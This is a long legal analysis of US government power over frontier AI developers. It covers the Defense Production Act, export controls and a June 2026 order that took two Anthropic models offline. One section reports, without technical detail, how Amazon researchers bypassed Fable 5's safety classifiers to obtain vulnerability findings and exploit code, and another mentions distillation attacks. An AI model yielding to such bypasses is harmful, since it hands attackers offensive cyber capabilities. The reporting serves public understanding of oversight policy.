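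The Act does not clearly let the government order a new kind of product. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security believe the government has this power. Baker disagrees, and writes that if Congress had intended such a power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Supporters of the broad view can cite Trump's 2020 order directing General Motors, a carmaker, to produce ventilators. That order did not test the government's power over a company that refuses, because General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a ventilator company and did not fight the order.

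The government's own regulations help Anthropic somewhat. Under 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), a company may reject a rated order if it is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are such terms, especially since the Pentagon had accepted them before.

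Both protections apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", in Rozenshtein's summary. The Commerce Secretary works for the same President as the Defense Secretary, so Anthropic could not count on them for long. But the Commerce Department can waive only its own regulation. It cannot give the President a power that the Act leaves out, and since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what the Act means.

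The Pentagon could avoid the regulation on rated orders by using the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary or appropriate. Government lawyers would argue that removing a usage limit is such a condition. Anthropic could reply that allocation means deciding who gets a scarce service, and that this power does not extend to rewriting a supplier's contract.

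Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slight advantage because the Act's allocation language is so broad. The Act's past use favors Anthropic. Joel Dodge, an attorney who directs industrial policy research at Vanderbilt University, told AP that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, "or to dictate its terms of service".

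The broad wording is the government's best argument, but it comes from a part of the Act that courts have rarely interpreted. Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, though that argument would be weaker here than in the tariff case, because Congress plainly authorized the President to compel some contracts.

### Could it demand a retrained model?

Some of Claude's limits come from its training and would remain even if Anthropic deleted every restriction in the contract. For example, the model might refuse to help select targets for an autonomous weapon. To remove those limits, the Pentagon would have to order Anthropic to retrain the model.

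Requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude looks much more like ordering a new product. Anthropic would have to assign engineers and computing power to build a version of Claude that it had chosen not to make. Under section 700.13(c), it could refuse unless the Commerce Department intervened. The government would rely mainly on the Act's definition of "services", which includes the "development" of a critical technology item. If retraining Claude is development, the President's power to allocate services might cover it. But a company can't allocate a service that nobody performs, so the government would need to show that it can order Anthropic to start performing it.

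The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it unlock iPhones, including by writing custom software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Another magistrate judge, in California, ordered Apple to help. The government dropped that case after getting into the phone another way, and no appeals court settled whether the Act allows such orders.

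The Pentagon would have a stronger case than the FBI did, because the DPA expressly lets the President compel companies to perform contracts, while the All Writs Act fills gaps in court procedure. But both disputes involve an order to build something that the company believes would make its product less safe. Rozenshtein notes that a judge may hesitate to stretch a general power that far, even when the statute allows some compulsion. Anthropic would also have a free-speech objection if its training choices count as expression.

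If the Pentagon had issued any of these formal orders, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because disobeying could be a crime, and to ask a court to suspend the order within days. The threat could also have worked without an order. Baker observes that the mere availability of a power is sometimes "sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation.

### Could the President use the Act to stop a release?

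Hegseth wanted more access to a model, but an official who wanted to restrict access to a dangerous one would have to argue that the Defense Production Act's power to allocate services includes a power to withhold them.

The best argument for this starts from the statute's text, which lets the President allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the President considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. National defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and official guidance allows agencies to use Title I to counter cyberattacks and terrorism as well as to recover from them. Allocation can also deny goods to some buyers. In 1951, a manufacturer that wanted copper for civilian goods could find that the government had reserved it for the military, and FEMA's 2020 rule kept masks from foreign buyers.

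In each of those cases, though, the government held goods back from some people so that others could have them. FEMA, for example, wanted the masks for American hospitals. A ban on anyone using a new model would not direct it to other users, so it is hard to describe as allocation. The Act's stated policy is to ensure adequate productive capacity and supply, and a ban would reduce supply. Ball and Frazier doubted that the President could find a clear basis in the Act even for mandatory testing, a milder step than a ban.

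Section 4511(b) adds another obstacle, because the President can control the general distribution of a model only after finding that it is scarce. Officials who want to stop a release are usually worried that too many people will have the model, and once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The computers that run a hosted model are scarce, so the President could more easily make the finding for hosted access, if section 4511(b) requires one for services at all.

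These arguments suggest that an order temporarily giving some users priority would be easier to defend than a ban. Suppose a developer is about to offer a hosted model that finds security flaws in software better than any earlier system. The President orders the developer to reserve its computing capacity for power companies, hospitals and government agencies for 30 days, so that they can repair their systems before criminals can use the model. That order would allocate a limited service among competing users for a recognized defense purpose. The public would have to wait because other users had priority. If the developer had plenty of spare capacity, a court would have good reason to suspect that the order was really a ban.

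The Institute for Law & AI describes two less direct approaches. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements, or it could order companies that failed to meet them to put other work ahead of developing dangerous frontier models. Either approach would create a limited licensing system without forbidding any release. The institute called this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and thought it unlikely. It noted that officials used their priority powers during the pandemic to increase production, not to prevent or regulate it.

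A court would probably reject a Title I order that permanently banned a model's release. A short-term order that gave defenders first use of a hosted model would have a reasonable chance of being upheld if the government could show a real shortage of capacity.

### Is existing law enough, and will it last?

In September 2026, Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for slower development of advanced AI. Trump replied on September 14 that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), it was unclear which rules he meant.

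Four days later, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Trump was referring to the DPA and existing national security laws. Experts replied that such Cold War-era tools "have never been tested against frontier models". For the DPA, this is true in the courts, since Biden's reporting rule and Hegseth's threat both ended without a ruling. The Act's criminal penalties don't establish a general power over developers either. They punish people who disobey the Act or an order under it, so they don't make it a crime to build a dangerous model.

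Others disputed whether existing law gives companies the right incentives. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, told MeriTalk that AI companies need stronger reasons to prevent their systems from causing harm (*Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*).

The Act is also temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it for only months at a time. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it in November until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The report's 2026 update records a further extension to September 30, 2026. In early September 2026, Trump signed a stopgap funding law that runs until December 11. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense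 production among the programs the law extended.

As of December 5, 2026, the Act was still in force, but most of it was due to expire on December 11, and no renewal had become public. A longer-term bill has bipartisan support. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress could also pass another short extension. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists a stopgap into January or March 2027 among the likelier outcomes for the programs expiring on December 11.

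If the Act lapses, the President will lose the Title I powers over contracts and allocation. The section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, so developers could still cooperate under it if the President approved. Congress let the Act lapse in 1990, before the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush reproduced some of its provisions by executive order during the war. A President who tried that against an unwilling AI developer would need another statute or would have to rely on constitutional power alone, as Truman did with the steel mills.

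## How did an export order take two AI models offline in June 2026?

When officials wanted two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in June 2026, they used export controls instead of the Defense Production Act.

### The release and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic rated as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work.

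Anthropic's relations with the security agencies were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organizations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

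Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

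An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic gave a different account, saying the government called at 1 p.m. and allowed the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but providing no details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, inside or outside the United States, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

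### How the controls came off

Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Lutnick made the first concession on Friday, June 26, in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

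Fable 5 stayed offline. The next day, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that other agencies had cleared it but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly because Anthropic was still working with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

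According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's June 30 letter listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Before releasing a model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, it would give the government access to the model and its safeguards. It would also share information about serious bypasses and provide staff and computing power for government testing. It had begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass is, based partly on how much the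 bypass lets an attacker do that existing tools do not.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, a law firm, points out that the letter contained no criteria for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore can't easily know what would count as a breach, and it has good reason to do more than the commitments require.

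### How serious was the flaw?

The administration saw danger in the abilities that the safeguards held back. David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, wrote in a June 13 post that a trusted partner had broken through the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused, according to Sacks's post as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Officials then "reluctantly" imposed the control. Before they acted, the NSA had checked Amazon's findings and concluded that users could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

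Officials could also cite Anthropic's repeated warnings that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration the company had reviewed as minor and previously known. Anthropic later gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to bypasses, so withdrawing a model whenever someone finds a narrow flaw would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

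Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. It doesn't fully answer the administration's larger worry, because a weaker model's success at the same tasks doesn't rule out that an attacker could get further with Fable 5. Anthropic says its review found that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set.

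The government has said little about its evidence. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office. According to Anthropic, researchers there agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

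Whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request depends on what officials asked for. The company fixed this flaw within 18 days. But according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted early in the talks on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build those.

### How an is-informed letter works

Most export controls are public rules. A company looks up its product on a published list, then checks where the product is going and who will use it. Some rules also depend on what the company knows about the buyer. For example, it needs a license if it knows its product is intended for Russian military intelligence.

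BIS uses is-informed letters to address risks that a company may not see. Once BIS has told the company that certain transactions carry an unacceptable risk, the company needs a license for them, even if it disagrees. A competitor selling a similar product is unaffected unless it gets a letter too. Rozenshtein notes that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The company can apply for a license, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial under the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited, so the requirement comes close to a ban in practice.

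BIS can skip public rulemaking because of ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), also covers the act's usual route to court. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review license applications, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval and that the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review.

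The letters are also confidential. Anthropic's became public only because Bloomberg published it on June 16. The day before, Rozenshtein had called the government's legal framework at least "facially plausible" but doubted that it covered every kind of access. After the text came out, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

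Lutnick cited two provisions. Both apply only if giving someone access to a hosted model is an export, which is disputed. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict access to the chatbot at all. Even if access is an export, each provision has other problems.

### Interim controls on emerging technology

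The first provision is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA. Congress wrote section 4817 to control new technologies that are essential to national security but that certain older control lists don't cover. It works in two steps:

1. The President leads a process in which several agencies identify such technologies. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed each one, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would slow its spread abroad. The process must include a period for public comment.
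2. The Commerce Secretary controls exports of the technologies that the agencies have identified. The Secretary can use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

The second step plainly allows an is-informed letter and gives the government a reasonable argument for worldwide reach. The Secretary must require a license for at least the countries under a US embargo, and the section sets no upper limit on the countries covered. The Secretary must also consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. A court might doubt that Lutnick did so, because the order treated a Canadian law firm and a Russian spy agency alike, but a duty to consider these factors leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion.

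The first step is a bigger problem for the government. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required interagency and public process before treating the models as an emerging technology. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked on what basis the department could bypass that process if it had not followed it. Agencies could hardly have identified Fable 5 by name and taken public comment in the three days between its release and the order, so the department would probably have to show that agencies had already identified a broader category that included it.

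The Secretary may place interim controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", so these controls are available only after the agencies have finished identifying the technology under that subsection. Government lawyers could argue that interim controls exist for emergencies and that waiting months for public comment would defeat their purpose, but the wording does not support them. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't remove the duty to take comments, because that duty comes from section 4817 itself.

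The department would also have to show that a model is "technology". ECRA defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Mondaq observes that the letter never identified that item.

### Military-intelligence end uses

The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notify a company directly, without first identifying a technology through a public process. But the rule, titled *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, has a much narrower target than the first provision.

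BIS can require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to certain countries' military-intelligence end users, or to a military-intelligence end use in those countries. The rule covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use is work such as developing, operating or repairing specified military equipment to support one of those organizations.

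The GRU would want a model that is very good at breaking into computers. Mondaq accepts that there was a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence, and a court would probably defer to BIS on that point. But the risk of the GRU using Fable 5 does not explain why a nurse in Toronto or an Anthropic engineer from France would need a license. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter restricted all foreign nationals without explaining which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

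The government's best answer is that the rule covers these intelligence services "wherever located" and allows BIS to act against diversion, in which an item reaches someone other than its stated buyer. For example, a Russian intelligence officer could open an account from Berlin under a false name. Since Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, officials could argue that only a worldwide requirement would keep such officers out.

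That argument is too broad, because it would also let BIS use a rule about a few countries' spies to require licenses for worldwide sales of almost any useful software. It also doesn't explain why the order required no license for Americans, since an officer who can pose as a German can also pose as an American. And the rule lets BIS require licenses for "specific" exports, a word that does not naturally describe access by every foreign person on earth.

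An order limited to users in the listed countries, or to accounts that officials had reason to link to those countries' intelligence services, would have fit section 744.22(b) much better. It would also have changed less, because Anthropic already blocked access to its products from inside China.

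## Is letting a foreigner use a hosted model an export?

Whether Lutnick's order could cover Anthropic's foreign customers depends on whether Anthropic exports something when its model answers their questions. BIS wrote its current definitions of "export" and "release" in 2016, years before companies sold access to frontier models.

### The definitions

ECRA controls "items", and an item is a commodity, software or technology. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2020) describe an export as including the sending of an item out of the United States "in any manner", and also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The regulations add detail:

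- *Technology* is information necessary to develop, produce, use, install or repair an item. It can take almost any form. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, quotes a list from the EAR that includes blueprints, formulae, manuals and written or spoken communications. The list also includes "models", but Mondaq points out that the word dates back to at least 1996 and so was not written with AI in mind.
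- *Export*, in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), means an actual shipment or transmission out of the country, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The second part leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. (The regulation also covers some transfers of spacecraft.)
- *Release*, in BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes technology or source code to that person in speech or writing.
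- *Deemed export* is the name for a release inside the United States. BIS treats it as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

An export doesn't always need a license. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that the EAR also covers items that are not on the Commerce Control List, the department's list of sensitive products. Exporters call these items EAR99, and a company needs a license for them only if another rule requires it, such as a rule about the buyer or an is-informed letter.

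### Sending weights abroad

If a developer copies a frontier model's weights to a customer's server in Germany, the government has a very strong claim that this is an export, because the weights have left the country.

The developer could argue that the model's weights are a long list of numbers, which is neither software nor technology, and the EAR doesn't cover information outside its definition of technology. But nobody can run the model without the weights, so they are necessary to use it. Rozenshtein, in a line the Harvard Law Review quotes, calls them "the actual technology item itself".

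No entry on the control list has named model weights since November 2026, so the developer would need a license for Germany only if BIS had sent it a letter requiring one or if a rule about the buyer or intended use applied.

### Showing weights to a foreign employee

If the developer gives a copy of the weights to an engineer in its San Francisco office who is a French citizen without a green card, BIS could treat this as a deemed export to France. The government has a fairly strong claim here, though it would have to prove more than if the developer had sent the weights abroad.

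The government has to show that a foreign engineer actually received the technology. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Access that is never used is not a release because it reveals nothing, so an engineer who has permission to open the weights file but never opens it has received no export. A manager who gives the engineer a password needs authorization only if the engineer's use of it releases the technology.

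The government also has to show that weights are technology rather than object code. The distinction doesn't matter when a developer sends weights to Germany, because sending any item abroad is an export. But releasing an item to a foreigner inside the United States is an export only if the item is technology or source code. A court would probably reject a developer's argument that weights resemble object code because a computer runs them and people can't read them. Someone who has the weights has the most valuable part of the model, while someone who has a program's object code still lacks its source code.

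A foreign employee who only types questions into the model, as a customer would, has a much stronger argument that no release has happened.

### A foreign user sends a prompt

The government's claim is weakest when a foreign customer only uses a hosted model. For example, a lawyer in Toronto might send a prompt to a server in Virginia and get back an answer. To call this an export of the model, the government would have to explain how the model left the country even though it stayed on the server. If the lawyer were a Canadian visiting Chicago, the government would have to identify technology or source code that the developer had released to the lawyer.

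BIS's past advice favors the developer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mondaq reports that companies across the industry have relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website after the June order. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS also said that the EAR did not cover renting out computing power, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology from the provider.

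These opinions don't bind a court, but their consistency would weaken any new claim by BIS that remote use had always been an export. Government lawyers might cite a regulation that limits reliance on advisory opinions, but that regulation stops people from using an opinion as proof that the EAR covers an item, and the cloud opinions reached the opposite conclusion.

Congress has also acted as though BIS lacks this power. In mid-January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the EAR. It had not become law by late November, and it will expire in January 2027 if this Congress does not enact it.

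The House vote is only modest evidence of what ECRA means, because one chamber's opinion in 2026 can't settle the meaning of a 2018 statute, and some members may have voted for the bill just to remove doubt. BIS's support for the bill is more awkward for the government. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advocated for it, apparently because officials believed they needed a change in the law.

### The government's best replies

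Government lawyers could argue that Congress gave BIS more power than BIS has used so far. ECRA's definition of an export "includes" two kinds of transaction, which leaves room for others, while BIS's definition uses "means", which limits the term to the transactions listed. The regulations also state that they show how far BIS has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends.

ECRA's statement of policy offers some support. It calls for officials to identify critical technologies and regulate their release to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". It also lists attacks on critical infrastructure among the dangers that export controls should address, and a model with strong hacking abilities could contribute to such attacks.

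This argument would support a future rule better than it supports the June order. An agency normally has to follow its own regulations until it changes them, and BIS had not changed its definition of an export when Lutnick sent the letter. BIS could change the definition quickly, without taking public comment first. A court would then have to decide whether ECRA allows the new definition. The developer would have a good argument that it doesn't, because in both of the statute's examples an item leaves the country or a foreign person receives technology or source code. The phrase about underlying transactions also concerns a "release", so a release would still be needed.

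Another reply is that a customer can copy much of what a model can do without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign AI companies have extracted abilities from its models this way. If a foreign laboratory can do this with enough access, the government could argue that the law should treat access like a transfer of the model.

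The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. Skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though the process is difficult and inefficient. BIS nevertheless lets foreign persons in the United States receive object code without treating it as a deemed export. On this analogy, a chat with a model shouldn't count as a release of its weights just because distillation is possible.

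The comparison is limited because sending object code abroad is still an export. But even a successful distiller abroad trains a different model on the answers and never receives the original weights. The strength of the distillation argument also depends on the customer. It is reasonable to suspect an account that sends millions of systematic queries and has links to a rival laboratory, but not the lawyer in Toronto who asks the model to check a contract.

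### An answer that contains controlled information

A model's answer can be an export even if access to the model is not. Suppose an engineer in China asks a hosted model how to build a controlled component of a chipmaking machine, and the model gives accurate, unpublished details that are necessary to produce it. The government would have a strong claim that the answer is an export, because those details count as technology and the server sent them abroad. If the engineer were in California, the answer would probably be a release, because BIS's definition of that term includes written exchanges.

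If a model writes a working program for breaking into a power company's network and sends it to a user abroad, it has sent software, which is an item under the export rules. The government doesn't have to show that the model itself was exported.

This theory is also limited because the EAR generally doesn't cover published information. Models learn much of what they know from public text, so an answer that repeats a textbook would usually be exempt. That exemption wouldn't cover a new result that the model works out, and the government's claim could therefore grow stronger as models get better at original engineering.

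Rozenshtein has suggested that the June order might be defensible because the developer releases the models' answers to its users, and individual answers could be technology if they contain information necessary to develop other items that the EAR regulates. The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter required a license for the two models by name, but did not mention their answers or identify the items those answers would help someone build. Most of the answers also didn't exist yet, so the government could point only to potential access, which BIS doesn't count as a release.

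Mondaq mentions a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned about the models' offensive outputs and was not claiming power over AI models in general. An order written that way would have a better legal basis. BIS could require a license before a model gives foreign users working attack code, and the developer could comply by blocking those answers while still letting foreigners use the model for other tasks, such as help with a contract. But this would rely more on the developer's safeguards, and officials in June did not trust Fable 5's to work.

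### Publishing weights openly

The EAR's exclusion for published information protects developers who release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through posting on a public website. The government therefore has a very weak claim over fully open weights under the current regulations, even though many foreigners will download them.

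BIS could argue that the developer exports the weights when it uploads them, before the public has them. But the regulation lists posting on the internet as a way to publish something, and it would be strange if a developer needed a license for the step that takes the weights outside the rules. An official guide in the 2001 Code of Federal Regulations also put technology that "has been or will be published" under a single heading.

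Section 734.7 leaves unclear whether some models count as "published". If a developer posts weights for download but forbids users to pass them on, BIS could argue that the weights are not published because the developer has restricted their further dissemination. A developer who wants the section's protection should allow people to share the weights.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might use the same exclusion for Fable 5, since it covers widely available software. That argument seems harder to make because, although the regulation mentions subscriptions open to anyone, Fable 5's subscribers could not obtain or redistribute the model.

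BIS can also narrow the exclusion for published material, and has done so twice. It controls some encryption software even after publication, and since 2020 it has done the same for certain computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. It could write a similar rule for the weights of dangerous models, but the developer could then challenge the rule on free-speech grounds.

Such an exception would do little good unless it took effect before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints. A related problem, according to ECRA's statement of policy, is that controls the United States imposes alone are generally less effective for items widely available from foreign sources.

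### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

BIS has tried once to control model weights through a public rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. It therefore did not restrict open publication. It also did not restrict hosted access, because it controlled the weights and not the use of the model. A companion provision extended American control to some weights produced abroad, which BIS treated as products of American technology.

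Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (2025). On May 13, the Trump administration announced it was abandoning the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS never enforced the control on weights, but entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A later rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, removed both the entry and the companion provision, as Holland & Knight explains.

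The episode helps the government only a little. It shows that BIS considered weights an item it could control, which supports a future order against sending them abroad. But BIS did not claim then that using a model amounted to receiving its weights, and it now has no listed control on weights.

Mondaq suggests that BIS could also publish technical criteria for models of concern under 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to control while it decides how to classify them permanently. Every developer would then know where the threshold was.

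### Renting advanced chips from abroad

The November rule that ended the AI Diffusion Rule also tested how far BIS can regulate remote access, though to chips rather than models. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best ones, but it appeared they could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips as companies built data centers there to serve customers in China.

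The new rule, at 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the center provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. A large amount means more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance".

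BIS calculates each chip's processing performance from its peak speed and the bit length of the numbers it processes, then adds the results for all the chips. The National Law Review estimates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the threshold, as would five racks of its newer GB200 system. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive more than twice that amount in a year without a license.

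A company cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among several centers that operate as one, because BIS adds their capacity together. An exporter must also find out who the data center's customers are. If the center won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows about the prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the concern. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

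### Why lawyers see a wider claim of power

WilmerHale concludes that BIS appears to be claiming more authority under ECRA than before. The rule regulates exports of chips, but it also seems to regulate a service that foreign companies provide after the chips have arrived. BIS had advised that this kind of service was outside the EAR. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, then issued the rule without waiting for Congress to pass the bill.

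Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls. BIS has a good argument for this when an exporter sends new chips abroad, because a physical item crosses a border and BIS has long set conditions based on how a buyer will use an item.

BIS also has a textual argument for regulating chips that are already abroad. ECRA lets it regulate an "in-country transfer", meaning a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a data center in Malaysia stops serving local banks and starts renting its chips to a Chinese AI company, BIS treats that as an in-country transfer, even though nobody moves the chips.

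The argument is much weaker for data centers whose use of the chips has not changed, because without a new shipment the government would have trouble finding an export, a reexport or a transfer to regulate. Centers that already provide significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition in the EAR would make such a license necessary.

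BIS also claims some of these arrangements were already illegal. A 2023 rule restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now reads that phrase to cover a Chinese company that rents more than half of a foreign data center's computing power, and says companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Companies that relied on the older cloud advice would have a strong objection to being told three years later that they had been breaking the law.

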